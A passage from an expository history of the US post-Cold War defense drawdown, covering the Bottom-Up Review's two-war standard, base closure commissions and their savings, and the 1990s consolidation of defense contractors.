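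The planners estimated from these scenarios that one war would take four or five Army divisions, ten fighter wings, 100 heavy bombers and four or five carriers, along with Marines and special forces. They roughly doubled these forces for two wars, and the review kept ten active divisions and twenty fighter wings, with seven of the wings in the reserves. It kept fewer than 200 bombers, but the planners expected to move some scarce aircraft from the first war to the second. It kept more carriers than two wars required because Aspin also wanted them to patrol distant regions in peacetime.

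The first analysis required a larger force than Clinton's budget could fund. Planners then proposed "win-hold-win", in which the United States would win one war while holding the enemy in a second, then send more forces to win the second. Aspin hinted at the idea in a speech on June 16, 1993. After members of Congress and allied governments criticized it, he switched to a promise to win two major regional wars "nearly simultaneously", which became the two-war standard.

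The published report gave two reasons for the two-war standard. If one war tied up all of America's forces, a second aggressor might take the opportunity to attack. A force able to win two wars would also be insurance against a single enemy that turned out to be stronger than expected. These arguments are reasonable, but the options in Aspin's report show that the change of standard added little to the force.

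| Option | Active Army divisions | Fighter wings, active + reserve | Carriers, active + reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win one war | 8 | 10 + 6 | 8 |
| Win one war, hold in a second | 10 | 13 + 7 | 10 |
| Win two wars (chosen) | 10 | 13 + 7 | 11 + 1 |
| Win two wars and run a smaller operation | 12 | 14 + 10 | 12 |

The second and third options have the same number of fighter wings and active divisions. The third adds two carriers, one of them for reserves and training, and better-prepared National Guard brigades. The rest of its added capability had to come from improvements such as more transport ships, equipment stored near likely battlefields and better anti-tank weapons. Larson and colleagues found that some of these improvements, particularly in transport, were not in place by 1999 as expected.

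Powell had testified in February 1992 that fighting two wars at nearly the same time would push even the larger Base Force close to its breaking point (Cohen 2018, *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews*). Aspin promised the same capability with fewer forces. His report rejected the largest option partly because it would eliminate any "peace dividend" the public expected.

### The missing savings

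The $104 billion was a savings target for fiscal 1995 to 1999, but Aspin's report identified only $91 billion: $24 billion from smaller forces, $19 billion from bases and overhead, $21 billion from missile defense and $32 billion from other weapons programs, less $5 billion for new activities such as peacekeeping. The Pentagon was to find the other $13 billion in its next budget review. More than half of the identified savings came from missile defense and other weapons programs, and only about a quarter from cutting forces.

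Larson and colleagues calculate that the government saved only about $15 billion over fiscal 1994 to 1999. Their period starts a year earlier than Aspin's, but that hardly affects the comparison. The defense program cost much more than the review had assumed. Some officials in the defense secretary's office reportedly said in private that they were counting on only about $17 billion.

There were also public warnings that Clinton's budget was too small for Aspin's force. In 1992, while still in Congress, Aspin had published four possible forces of his own. His Option C, which closely resembled the force he later chose, would have cost somewhat more than $270 billion a year. The Heritage Foundation's *Thumbs Down to the Bottom-Up Review* pointed out that Clinton planned to spend only $246 billion in fiscal 1997. The Foundation wanted a larger defense budget, but the comparison used Aspin's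 own estimate.

Larson and colleagues report that the services cut units fairly quickly. Savings still fell short of $104 billion, mainly because the remaining forces cost more to run than planned.

### The 1997 review

By the time of the first Quadrennial Defense Review, American troops had served in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia, and American aircraft patrolled Iraq. None of these operations fitted the two-war standard. Officials considered replacing it, but each alternative favored some services over others, and they did not think a change was worth the bureaucratic fights. Cohen, who interviewed several of the people involved, writes that General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, effectively ruled out major changes. Defense Secretary William Cohen said the standard "signals our resolve to friends and foes alike".

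The review therefore kept Iraq and Korea as its model threats and still required the military to be able to fight two overlapping wars. It added a requirement to handle several smaller operations at once, but continued to treat these as secondary tasks for forces built for major wars.

William Cohen expected a flat budget of about $250 billion a year, so the review promised no new peace dividend. It aimed to save on people and existing programs to buy more modern weapons. The review cut 60,000 active troops, 55,000 reservists and 80,000 civilians. It also reduced the planned purchase of F-22 fighters from 438 to 339 and the attack submarine force from 73 to 50.

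Even the review's supporters had trouble naming a new idea in it. Its promised shift of money to new weapons largely failed. Operating costs kept absorbing procurement funds, the Air Force fell behind on its personnel cuts, and Congress refused to authorize more base closures.

### How the troops left

The number of people on active duty fell from about 2.15 million in 1985 to about 1.4 million in 1998, according to the Pentagon's historical tables. The 1998 total was slightly lower than in June 1950, when the Korean War began.

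If the services had shrunk only by recruiting fewer people, they would have ended up with too many sergeants and too few privates, so they also needed people in mid-career to leave. Most of these people had a strong reason to stay, because the military paid no pension to anyone who left with less than twenty years of service.

In December 1991 Congress created two payments for service members who volunteered to leave after more than six but fewer than twenty years. One was a lump sum of 15 percent of annual basic pay for each year served. The other was a yearly payment of 2.5 percent of annual basic pay for each year served, and it lasted twice as many years as the person had served. A sergeant with ten years of service and annual basic pay of $20,000 could choose either $30,000 at once or $5,000 a year for twenty years, a total of $100,000.

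Most people took the lump sum. In a 2001 study of more than 65,000 of these choices, the economists John Warner and Saul Pleeter estimated that this saved the government $1.7 billion. The yearly payments were the better deal for anyone who could borrow at less than about 17 percent interest. Congress also let the services offer early retirement after fifteen years. The services still forced some people out, but these offers let them avoid many dismissals.

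### Was the new force too large or too small?

Critics attacked the reviews from opposite sides. Conetta (1996), in *The Development of America's post-Cold War Military Posture*, called the result the Cold War posture "writ small". The United States still had heavy armored divisions, large carriers and expensive piloted aircraft. It had planned to cut military personnel by only a third, even though the vanished Soviet alliance could have mobilized eight million soldiers. Officials talked of bringing forces home, but the share of active troops based in the United States rose only from 75 to 79 percent.

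Conetta attributed this to institutional habits and worst-case assumptions, which can add up without any politician noticing. For example, if the Pentagon has to ship an army to the Gulf, it needs about half as many ships when each has time for two trips instead of one. Assuming a few days' less warning can therefore greatly increase the number of ships required. Planners also wanted to finish a war in 100 days and assumed that reserve combat units needed 75 to 120 days of training first. Under those assumptions, reservists would contribute little, and the country needed more full-time soldiers. Conetta also argued that the enemy in Aspin's scenarios was a composite, stronger than any of the countries it was based on.

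Isenberg (1994) went further in *The Pentagon's Fraudulent Bottom-Up Review*, accusing the Pentagon of designing the review to exaggerate threats and protect its budget. Some evidence supports a milder version of this charge. Powell had settled on the rough size of the Base Force before his staff studied regional wars in detail. When Gray objected to the cut in Marines, the Joint Staff turned to war scenarios to show that Powell's number was sufficient. One service chief told Snider that someone had decided in advance what was needed and then made sure the planning produced it.

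But Powell had used the same method to propose cuts that the services did not want, and he identified Korea and the Gulf as dangers before Iraq's invasion of Kuwait gave him an example to cite. In 1993 the budget constrained the planners at least as much as the choice of enemies did. The record fits Conetta's explanation better than Isenberg's.

Larson and colleagues at RAND reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Conetta. They judged that Aspin's forces were too small and had too little money for their strategy. The main problem was peacekeeping. Aspin's report assumed that a large peace operation might need 50,000 people, who would come from the forces meant for major wars and would have to leave if two wars broke out. By some accounts, peace operations between 1993 and 1998 occupied as many forces as a major war. The 1997 review again underestimated the demands of peacekeeping, and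 by the fall of 1998 the service chiefs were warning that the risks of fighting two wars had grown.

RAND did this work for the Air Force, which had an interest in a larger budget, but the missed savings and the heavy use of troops are well documented. Conetta also agreed that the budget did not match the strategy. He blamed overly ambitious goals, while RAND put more weight on the costs that planners had ignored.

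Operations spending per service member had risen during the drawdown, so the readiness problems are weak evidence that the defense budget as a whole was too small. They are better evidence that the government had given its forces too much to do. It could have responded by spending more, dropping the two-war standard, or sending fewer troops on peace operations. America's military rivals were not forcing it to spend more either. The Project on Defense Alternatives' *The Defense Strategy Review Page* calculated that the American share of world military spending rose from 28 to 34 percent between 1986 and 1994, because other countries cut faster.

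Cohen found that the services and their allies in Congress came to use the two-war standard as a floor in later budget fights, as Powell had wanted to use the Base Force. They included some who had first attacked Aspin's force as too small. Later reviews gradually moved away from planning for smaller versions of Cold War battles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Quadrennial Defense Review 2010*. The National Defense Strategy of 2018 abandoned the standard outright. Instead of planning for two wars against middling powers, the Pentagon would size its forces to defeat one great power, either China or Russia, according to an article in *The Strategist* (2020).

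## The base closure commissions

With a third fewer troops, the American military needed fewer bases. Yet when the drawdown began in 1985, the Pentagon had not closed a major base in the United States for about eight years. To overcome its own resistance to closures, Congress eventually let commissions draw up the lists of bases to close or realign, in a process called Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC). "Realignment" means moving units or jobs away from a base that stays open.

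### Why closures stopped in 1977

Until the 1970s, defense secretaries closed bases largely as they pleased. Robert McNamara marked 95 installations for closure on a single day in November 1964, two weeks after a presidential election. Members of Congress protested such lists, but the Pentagon closed the bases anyway, as Twight recounts in *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism* (1989). After the Pentagon named another 147 candidates for closure or realignment in 1976, Congress passed a law restricting closures and made it permanent in 1977.

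The law covered any base with at least 300 civilian jobs. Before closing one, the defense secretary had to study the economic, environmental and strategic consequences, notify Congress, and wait at least 60 days. The environmental study alone took a year or more, and opponents could challenge it in court. The delay gave Congress time to block the closure, for example by refusing to pay for buildings at the units' new base. When the Air Force proposed closing Mather Air Force Base in California, Congress banned spending even on a study of the closure. Lawrence Korb, then a Pentagon official, called the law "the functional equivalent of giving Congress a veto".

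Members of Congress fought base closures because each one noticeably hurt a single district, while the savings were spread over the whole country. Twight put the possible savings at $2 billion to $5 billion a year, or roughly $8 to $20 per American, which few voters would notice.

Only a few members of Congress stood to lose from any one closure. *Update on the Military Base Realignment and Closure Process* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, attributes the deadlock partly to members who protected bases in other districts because they feared that their own might be next.

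The political scientist Kenneth Mayer gives examples of the results in *The Limits of Delegation*, a 1999 article for the Cato Institute. The Army founded Fort Douglas in Utah in 1862 to guard telegraph and stagecoach routes. It stayed open until the 1988 closures, by which time much of it stood in the middle of a university campus. The Naval Academy started a dairy farm in 1911 after contaminated milk gave its students typhoid. When the Navy tried to close the farm in 1965, Congress passed a law to keep it open that lasted until 1998.

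Members of Congress also had reason to distrust the Pentagon and were unwilling to give defense secretaries back their old freedom to close bases. In 1986, when Congress asked for budget cuts, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger offered to close three bases, each in the district of a leading Democrat.

### The 1990 act, step by step

In 1987 Representative Dick Armey, a Texas Republican, proposed letting a bipartisan commission choose which bases to close. The first commission chose 16 major bases in 1988, but the defense secretary had appointed its members, so some in Congress doubted that it was impartial. In January 1990 Dick Cheney, by then defense secretary, tried to close 35 more bases without a commission. Democrats complained that their districts would suffer 98 percent of the job losses. That November Congress passed the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act, which set up rounds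 of closures in 1991, 1993 and 1995.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the process in *Military Bases* (1997). Each round went through these steps:

1. The Pentagon published its criteria for choosing bases and took public comments. Military value came first, ahead of savings and the effect on the local economy.
2. The services collected data on their bases, and officials had to certify that the data were accurate.
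3. The defense secretary sent the commission a list of proposed closures and realignments.
4. GAO audited the Pentagon's selection process and reported to the commission and Congress. In 1995 it had 45 days to do so.
5. The commission held public hearings and could add bases to the list or remove them. The president appointed its members in consultation with congressional leaders.
6. The president accepted or rejected the whole list.
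7. Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list by passing a joint resolution. If it did not, the Pentagon had to carry out the closures within six years.

The president could return the list to the commission but could not edit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. The secretary, the commission and the president had to finish within about six months. Some officials told GAO that they could have used more time for analysis, but most thought the tight deadlines helped force decisions.

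The 1990 act also made closure the default if Congress did nothing. Under the 1977 law, Congress could stop a closure by withholding construction money. The new act funded closures from a special account, and they went ahead unless both houses voted to stop all of them.

### Why a package passes when single closures fail

A hypothetical legislature has nine members, five of whom have an old military base in their district. Closing one old base saves $9 million a year, which lowers taxes by $1 million in every district. The district that loses the base also loses $6 million a year in local income.

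Suppose the defense ministry proposes these closures one at a time. Even if all five bases closed, each of the five districts would gain only $5 million in lower taxes and lose $6 million in income. The five members therefore agree to protect one another's bases, and every closure fails by five votes to four.

Now suppose a commission lists three of the five bases, and members must accept or reject the list as it stands.

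| Members | Effect of the list on each district ($ million a year) | Vote on a single closure | Vote on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 with no old base | +3 | For | For |
| 2 with an old base that is not on the list | +3 | Against | For |
| 3 with an old base that is on the list | −3 | Against | Against |
| Result | | Fails, 4 to 5 | Passes, 6 to 3 |

The two members whose bases are not on the list decide the outcome. They no longer need protection from the other three, because nobody can add their bases to the list.

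The ban on amendments is essential. If members could remove bases from the list, saving one base would cost each of the other districts only $1 million. The three members with bases on the list could vote together and win over two colleagues by promising each a new road worth more than $1 million. They could then save the other two bases the same way.

This arithmetic does not explain why the five members would agree to a commission, since on average they can expect to lose by it. Mayer suggests that real members of Congress agreed because deficits were growing by the late 1980s, and most members accepted that some bases had to close, as long as they were in other members' districts. A commission would also take the blame for the closures. Members who lost a base could still protest for their voters, as Frank Tejeda of San Antonio did in 1995 in a speech he compared to a "primal scream".

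The House voted 381 to 43 against rejecting the 1988 list. Mayer found that attempts to reject the commissions' lists usually failed by at least seven to one.

### Costs and savings of the first four rounds

The four commissions chose 97 of the country's 495 major bases for closure: 16 in 1988, 54 in 1991 and 1993 combined, and 27 in 1995. They also closed many smaller sites. In 1997 the Pentagon expected the closures to cost $23 billion through 2001, save $5.6 billion a year after that, and eliminate about 107,000 civilian defense jobs.

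Closing a base costs money at first, because the Pentagon must build elsewhere, move people and equipment, and clean up contaminated land. In fiscal 1996, annual savings exceeded annual costs for the first time, by $100 million. Cumulative savings passed cumulative costs in 1998, ten years after the first commission. By the end of fiscal 2001, the Pentagon had spent $22.0 billion and saved an estimated $38.7 billion, according to GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2002).

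The savings figure is much less reliable than the cost figure. It depends on an estimate of what the Pentagon would have spent if the bases had stayed open, and GAO repeatedly complained that the services rarely updated their savings estimates. Accounting systems record spending, so tracking savings takes a separate effort. Some officials told GAO that the services had no incentive to make that effort because they feared that documented savings would lead to smaller budgets.

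Even if the savings estimates were too high, the closures had paid for themselves by 2001 as long as the true savings were at least 57 percent of the reported amount. The Pentagon's cost figures left out $1.5 billion in federal aid to affected communities and $3.5 billion in cleanup planned for later years. Including both raises the threshold to 70 percent. In 1998, the Congressional Budget Office estimated annual savings at about $5 billion, or 89 percent of the Pentagon's estimate of $5.6 billion.

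Land sales were a much bigger disappointment. In 1990 the Pentagon expected to raise $2.4 billion by selling the bases on the 1988 list, but by 1995 it had received only $65.7 million. It had overestimated the land's value and overlooked laws that gave federal agencies first claim, followed by state and local governments, which could often get land free for parks, schools or airports. At Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, a developer would have paid $3.5 million for the base's golf course, but the government gave it to the city. Such transfers cost the Pentagon revenue but compensated the places that lost bases.

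Cleanup costs were hard to predict. At one site, the estimate rose from $11 million to more than $114 million after detailed studies. The Pentagon excluded cleanup costs when choosing which bases to close because it had to clean up its land whether or not a base closed, and GAO agreed with this approach. Counting all cleanup as a cost of closure therefore overstates what the closures cost, although closing a base could make the work more urgent and the standards stricter.

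By September 2020 the Pentagon had spent $12.9 billion on cleaning up and looking after sites from the first four rounds of base closures, according to figures in GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022). The Pentagon expected to finish cleanup at the last site from the 1993 round in 2084. A summary of the fiscal 2027 defense bill by House Armed Services Committee Democrats lists another $422 million for cleanup at closed bases.

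Even after four rounds, the Pentagon thought it had too many bases. It had aimed to cut its domestic facilities by 30 percent, measured by replacement cost, close to the 35 percent cut in active-duty troops. But its proposals for 1995 would have brought the total cut to only 21 percent. The services had resisted sharing repair depots, laboratories and hospitals. The nuclear weapons laboratories belonged to the Department of Energy, so the commissions had no authority over them.

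### What happened to the towns

Using county data on closures from 1971 to 1994, Hooker and Knetter (2001), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures*, found that counties generally lost few jobs beyond those on the base. Income per person hardly changed on average. Members of Congress had expected closures to devastate local economies, and forecasts often assumed that each job lost on a base would lead to further job losses in local shops and suppliers.

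A RAND study of three closures in California, which GAO summarized in 1997, helps explain why. Military retirees who had used the bases' shops and clinics began spending their money in town. Working spouses of service members moved away, leaving jobs for local people. RAND found that the effects were "not catastrophic" and that individuals and companies suffered more than whole communities did.

In 2002 GAO studied 62 communities near major closures and found that 44 had unemployment below the national average in the first nine months of 2001. In 33 of the 62, incomes had grown at least as fast as the national average between 1996 and 1999. This is weaker evidence than Hooker and Knetter's, because a community can beat the national average and still be worse off than if it had kept its base. Local officials told GAO that the strong economy of the 1990s had helped their communities recover.

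Average effects can obscure serious damage in individual communities. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011) warned that closures may do more harm in communities that have been declining for some time. Some small towns still did well, such as Beeville, Texas, where state prisons and small manufacturers were expected to bring 1,500 jobs after the closure of the naval air station eliminated 900 civilian defense jobs.

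Workers did not always share in a town's recovery. By 1997 the Pentagon had found other government jobs for about 23,000 employees, some of whom had to move. Those who stayed sometimes had to accept lower pay.

### The dispute over McClellan and Kelly

The 1995 list included two large Air Force bases with repair depots, McClellan in Sacramento, California, and Kelly in San Antonio, Texas. President Clinton, who faced re-election the following year, accepted the list, but the White House announced that it would keep most of the jobs where they were by giving the depots' work to private contractors.

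The all-or-nothing rule could not prevent this because it covered only which bases would close, and the White House was changing how two of the closures would work. Many members of Congress saw the changes as political interference. In the invented legislature, the equivalent would be the president waiting until after the vote to return most of the lost income to one of the three losing districts. Members would be less willing to accept the next list if they thought others could negotiate exemptions.

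In 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen asked for new rounds in 1999 and 2001, and Congress refused. Mayer attributes the refusal partly to the depot dispute, but he also points out that the easiest closures were over and that the deficit was turning into a surplus, which made the savings less important. All of this happened within a few years, so it is difficult to say how much the dispute contributed by itself.

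The Air Force reported no savings from the two bases before its fiscal 2000 budget because it was unsure what would happen to the depots' work. It later estimated savings of $381 million through 2001.

### The 2005 round and the end of closures

Congress authorized one more round in its defense bill for fiscal 2002. The Pentagon wanted to use it to reorganize the military as well as save money. The 2005 commission noted that the goal of earlier rounds had been to reap a "peace dividend", while many of the new proposals were meant to improve the military's capabilities. Some would take a very long time to pay off or never would. In *Military Bases*, testimony to the commission, Walker (2005) described 222 recommendations involving 837 separate actions. The Pentagon expected them to save nearly $50 billion over twenty years, but the commission called the savings "vastly overestimated".

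The table compares all five rounds, using GAO's 2022 figures in billions of dollars. The first estimates come from the Pentagon's budget requests and exclude most cleanup costs.

| Round | First estimate of cost | Spent by September 2020 | Reported annual savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 1993 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 1995 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
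| 2005 | 18.3 | 35.9 | 4.0 |

The first four rounds cost about three and a half years' worth of their reported savings, while the 2005 round cost about nine years' worth. Construction was a large part of the problem, as its cost rose from the commission's estimate of $13.2 billion to $24.5 billion (GAO 2013). The 2005 round also closed far fewer major bases. *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment* puts the total for all five rounds at 121, and subtracting the 97 from the first four leaves 24 for 2005.

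The Pentagon says the five rounds together save $12 billion a year. *Base Instincts* (2025), in which the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense argues for more closures, puts the figure at $13.8 billion after adjusting for inflation and cleanup. But GAO found that the Pentagon no longer had complete records of how it had calculated its savings, and judged that the old estimates were unlikely to still be valid.

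No round has followed the one in 2005. The Pentagon included a request for one in each of its budgets for fiscal 2013 to 2018, and Congress declined every time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). Opponents had several arguments besides the cost of the 2005 round. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *BRAC Logic*, Representative Rob Wittman, who chaired a House subcommittee on military readiness, objected that the government had not yet settled the size of the forces or finished reviewing its bases overseas.

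The case for closures also became less clear. In 2017 the Pentagon said that 22 percent of its facilities were excess, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to support a reasonable estimate. A 2020 study found that the Army and Air Force had some excess space, while the Navy and Marine Corps mostly had too little. The spare space was often scattered among buildings that the services still needed, so they could not get rid of it by closing a base. As of May 2025 the Pentagon had not asked for another round since 2017, and the services planned to demolish or consolidate individual buildings instead.

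The closure acts were temporary, and whenever one expired, the 1977 restrictions applied again. In 2011 Congress added a further reporting requirement for moving more than 1,000 service members away from a base. This history partly supports Higgs's argument that an institution's clients help to preserve it, because Congress gave up its power to protect individual bases only temporarily, though long enough to close about a fifth of the major ones.

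## The mergers of defense contractors

Procurement funding fell by more than half between fiscal 1985 and 1993, and defense contractors charged the cost of their idle plants to their remaining contracts. Congress could use a commission to close underused military bases, but not these privately owned plants. The Clinton administration let the companies decide which of them would survive, but it urged them to merge and helped pay for the mergers.

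### The "Last Supper"

One evening in 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin hosted 20 to 25 heads of defense companies in his Pentagon dining room. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, sat next to Aspin and asked why they were there. Aspin told him that he would find out in a few minutes and probably wouldn't like it, as Augustine recalled in WBUR's 2023 radio program *The last supper*.

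After dinner Aspin's deputy, William Perry, showed a chart of 16 kinds of military equipment, with the number of companies making each kind and the number the Pentagon could afford to keep in business. It could afford two companies for six of the kinds and only one for seven. A Pentagon study that year had concluded that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five, and one maker of bombers instead of three, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). Aspin and Perry said they would not choose the survivors. Perry later said he expected some companies to go out of business and that "we will stand by and watch it happen".

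When a reporter asked about the dinner the next day, Augustine called it "a last supper", and it became known by that name. He remembered that the other guests seemed to think the warning applied to every company but their own.

Donald Yockey, the Bush administration's head of acquisition, had delivered much of the message a year earlier, in 1992, when he told defense executives that mergers were inevitable and that the Pentagon would not pick winners. Mullins (2025) points out in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, a study for Vanderbilt University, that Perry went further by recommending mergers and offering to reimburse some of their costs.

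### "Payoffs for layoffs"

Many defense contracts let a company bill the government for a share of its overhead. On July 21, 1993, John Deutch, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, wrote in a memo that companies could also bill for restructuring costs after a merger, such as the cost of closing plants, moving equipment and paying severance. Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs".

Deutch described the memo as a clarification of existing rules, but Korb (1996) gives good reasons to doubt that in *Merger Mania*. The Bush administration had refused to reimburse Hughes Aircraft for $112 million in costs from its purchase of General Dynamics' missile division, and the Pentagon's own contract managers advised Deutch against allowing such claims. Even the industry's trade association, which wanted the payments, called the memo an important policy change. Deutch did not tell Congress,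 which found out nine months later when Martin Marietta tried to recover about $60 million of the $208 million it had paid for General Dynamics' space division.

Whether the payments saved the Pentagon money depends on what the companies would have done without them. Suppose two merged companies spend $50 million to close a spare factory that costs $20 million a year to run, and the Pentagon bears all of their overhead. The Pentagon pays the $50 million, saves $20 million a year, and recovers its money in two and a half years. But if the companies would have closed the factory anyway, the Pentagon has spent $50 million on savings it would have received for free.

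Korb thought the companies would have merged without a subsidy. Northrop and Martin Marietta had bid against each other for the aircraft maker Grumman, and the winning offer was nearly 40 percent above the market price. Buyers that could pay that much hardly needed a subsidy, and part of any subsidy would probably end up in the sale price. Korb also doubted the promised savings. Hughes said its 1992 purchase had saved the Pentagon $600 million, but the Pentagon's inspector general could not verify the claim.

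Seven merged companies reported spending $1.2 billion on restructuring and eliminating about 18,000 jobs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998). Only about $115 million of that went to workforce reductions, mostly severance pay, so the nickname is misleading about where the money went. By the end of September 1998, the Pentagon had certified that savings from six mergers should exceed the restructuring costs, GAO reported that December. Those savings were projected, so the certifications do not settle Korb's objection.

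### The largest mergers and the blocked ones

Korb puts the value of defense mergers at about $300 million in 1991 and $14.2 billion in 1993. In *Competitive Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, Cooper told a Senate subcommittee in March 1998 that fifty mergers had taken place in just a few years. The table lists some of the largest mergers and three that the government stopped.

| Year | Buyer | Target | Result |
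| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Alliant Techsystems | Olin's ammunition division | Blocked |
| 1993 | Martin Marietta | General Electric's aerospace division | Completed |
| 1993 | Lockheed | General Dynamics' aircraft division | Completed |
| 1994 | Northrop | Grumman | Completed |
| 1995 | Lockheed | Martin Marietta (merger) | Completed |
| 1996 | Lockheed Martin | Loral | Completed |
| 1997 | Boeing | McDonnell Douglas | Completed |
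| 1997 | Raytheon | Defense businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments | Completed |
| 1998 | Lockheed Martin | Northrop Grumman | Abandoned after a government lawsuit |
| 2022 | Lockheed Martin | Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines | Abandoned after a government lawsuit |

The Northrop Grumman deal, worth about $11 billion, was the largest merger the government had ever challenged. Attorney General Janet Reno announced the lawsuit in March 1998 at the Department of Justice's *Press Conference Regarding the Proposed Lockheed-Northrop Merger* (1998). Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's new head of acquisition, said the deal would reduce the number of effective suppliers of airborne early warning radar from two to one.

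The Pentagon also objected to vertical integration, in which one company makes both a weapon and its parts. Lockheed Martin built aircraft, and Northrop Grumman made much of the electronics that aircraft carry. A combined company would have a reason to choose its own electronics even when a competitor's were better or cheaper. It could also refuse to share important know-how with rival aircraft makers. Augustine, by then head of Lockheed Martin, had warned the government about this in 1996.

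The government asked Lockheed Martin to sell some of its electronics businesses, but the company refused. It withdrew its bid on July 16, 1998, as Government Executive's *The End of Merger Mania* (1998) reported.

Defense Secretary William Cohen insisted that the policy was unchanged and that the market had become more concentrated. Augustine complained that officials had changed the policy without telling the industry, which he compared to putting up a sign that forbids speeding without giving the limit. He had a point. A consistent policy of keeping two competitors would have allowed mergers until two were left and then blocked the next, but Perry's chart had shown seven kinds of equipment for which the Pentagon could afford only one company.

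### Did 51 contractors become five?

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) states that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors fell from 51 to 5. It cites a 2002 government commission, but the figure is older. At the press conference in March 1998, Gansler showed a chart on which more than 50 firms became five, and mentioned that it left out General Dynamics and other firms that still existed.

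That July, Air & Space Forces Magazine used the heading "When 51 Equals Five" to describe how 51 separate companies had combined into five since about 1984: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and Litton. Some of the 51 had been subcontractors. Gansler's similar chart also included parts of larger companies, such as Westinghouse's electronics group. The Pentagon's 2022 report also gives 51 as the original number of companies, but lists General Dynamics among the five instead of Litton.

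The figure counts the predecessors of five companies and leaves out every contractor that stayed independent. A count like this would show a collapse in the number of firms in almost any industry where large firms buy small ones.

The five largest contractors' share of the Pentagon's contract dollars rose from 21.7 percent in fiscal 1990 to 31.3 percent in fiscal 2000, according to Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*. More than two-thirds of the money still went to other companies. Much of the increase came from mergers between companies that were already large contractors. In 1990, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Raytheon, Hughes, Northrop and Grumman together received 22.9 percent. Ten years later, the four companies they had merged into received 28.1 percent.

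The overall share makes the industry look more competitive than it was, though, because a shipyard cannot bid to build a missile. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998) counted the prime contractors in 12 markets that the Pentagon considered important and found that their number had fallen greatly in ten. The table gives GAO's figures for 1990 and 1998, followed by the Pentagon's for 2020.

| Market | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
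| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tactical wheeled vehicles | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Helicopters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic missiles | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |

These figures are better evidence of lost competition than the fall from 51 to 5. Half of the ten markets lost more contractors after 1998, even though the defense budget rose for much of that time.

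### Why the companies merged

Companies began leaving the defense business before the budget fell. Mullins cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors dropped from 118,489 to 38,007 between 1982 and 1987. As foreign competitors took civilian business from American manufacturers, the manufacturers that remained relied more on military orders. By 1985 the military accounted for 93 percent of new ship construction and repair work. Such companies had little other business when the Pentagon ordered less.

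Mullins cites two statistical studies to argue that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. The economist Nayantara Hensel found that defense mergers tracked mergers in the rest of the economy more closely than they tracked Pentagon outlays. Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield built on this work and concluded that the consolidation would have occurred "with or without DoD's explicit approval".

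Hensel's comparison probably understates the effect of budget cuts, because outlays lag behind new orders, and executives deciding whether to sell a company care about the orders they expect. A 2018 Boston Consulting Group study, cited in the Pentagon's 2022 report, did find a link with budgets, with defense mergers averaging $10 billion to $11 billion a year when defense spending was falling and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after September 11, 2001.

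But budget cuts alone don't explain the timing of the mergers. In Carril and Duggan's data, the top five companies' share of contracts stayed roughly flat for nine years, though budgets fell in most of them, and then began to climb quickly in 1994. That was soon after the dinner, but banks and media companies were also merging in those years, so we can't tell from the date whether the dinner or the wider wave of mergers mattered more. Some of the deals also predate the dinner. Martin Marietta's plan to buy General Electric's aerospace division was public by November 1992.

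The Pentagon probably had more influence on the mergers through antitrust policy than through what Perry said at dinner. Brady and Greenfield may well be right that the companies needed no encouragement to merge, but the government could still sue to stop them. Augustine recalled that antitrust officials had made the General Electric purchase very difficult. He told Perry that if the Pentagon wanted consolidation, it should get the rest of the government to "get with the program", and the deal went through. In 1998 the Pentagon sided with the antitrust officials, and Lockheed Martin had to give up buying Northrop Grumman.

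### What the mergers did to contracts

Carril and Duggan produced the most careful study of whether the mergers hurt the Pentagon as a customer. They looked at how often it awarded contracts without competition or after receiving only one bid, and how often it used cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays a company's costs plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, by contrast, the company generally bears any cost overruns.

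Their data cover nearly all Pentagon contracts of at least $25,000 from fiscal 1985 to 2001, about 4.3 million awards and contract changes. They sorted these into 97 product markets, such as guided missiles, and measured how concentrated each market was each year. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

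A monopoly has an index of 1, and a market with ten equal companies has an index of 0.1.

Simply comparing concentrated markets with less concentrated ones could be misleading. A company that invents a much better radar will gain market share, and the Pentagon may stop asking others to bid, without any merger having taken place. Carril and Duggan therefore isolated the part of the rise in concentration that they could predict from four large mergers: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes and Texas Instruments. If companies with market shares $a$ and $b$ merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by

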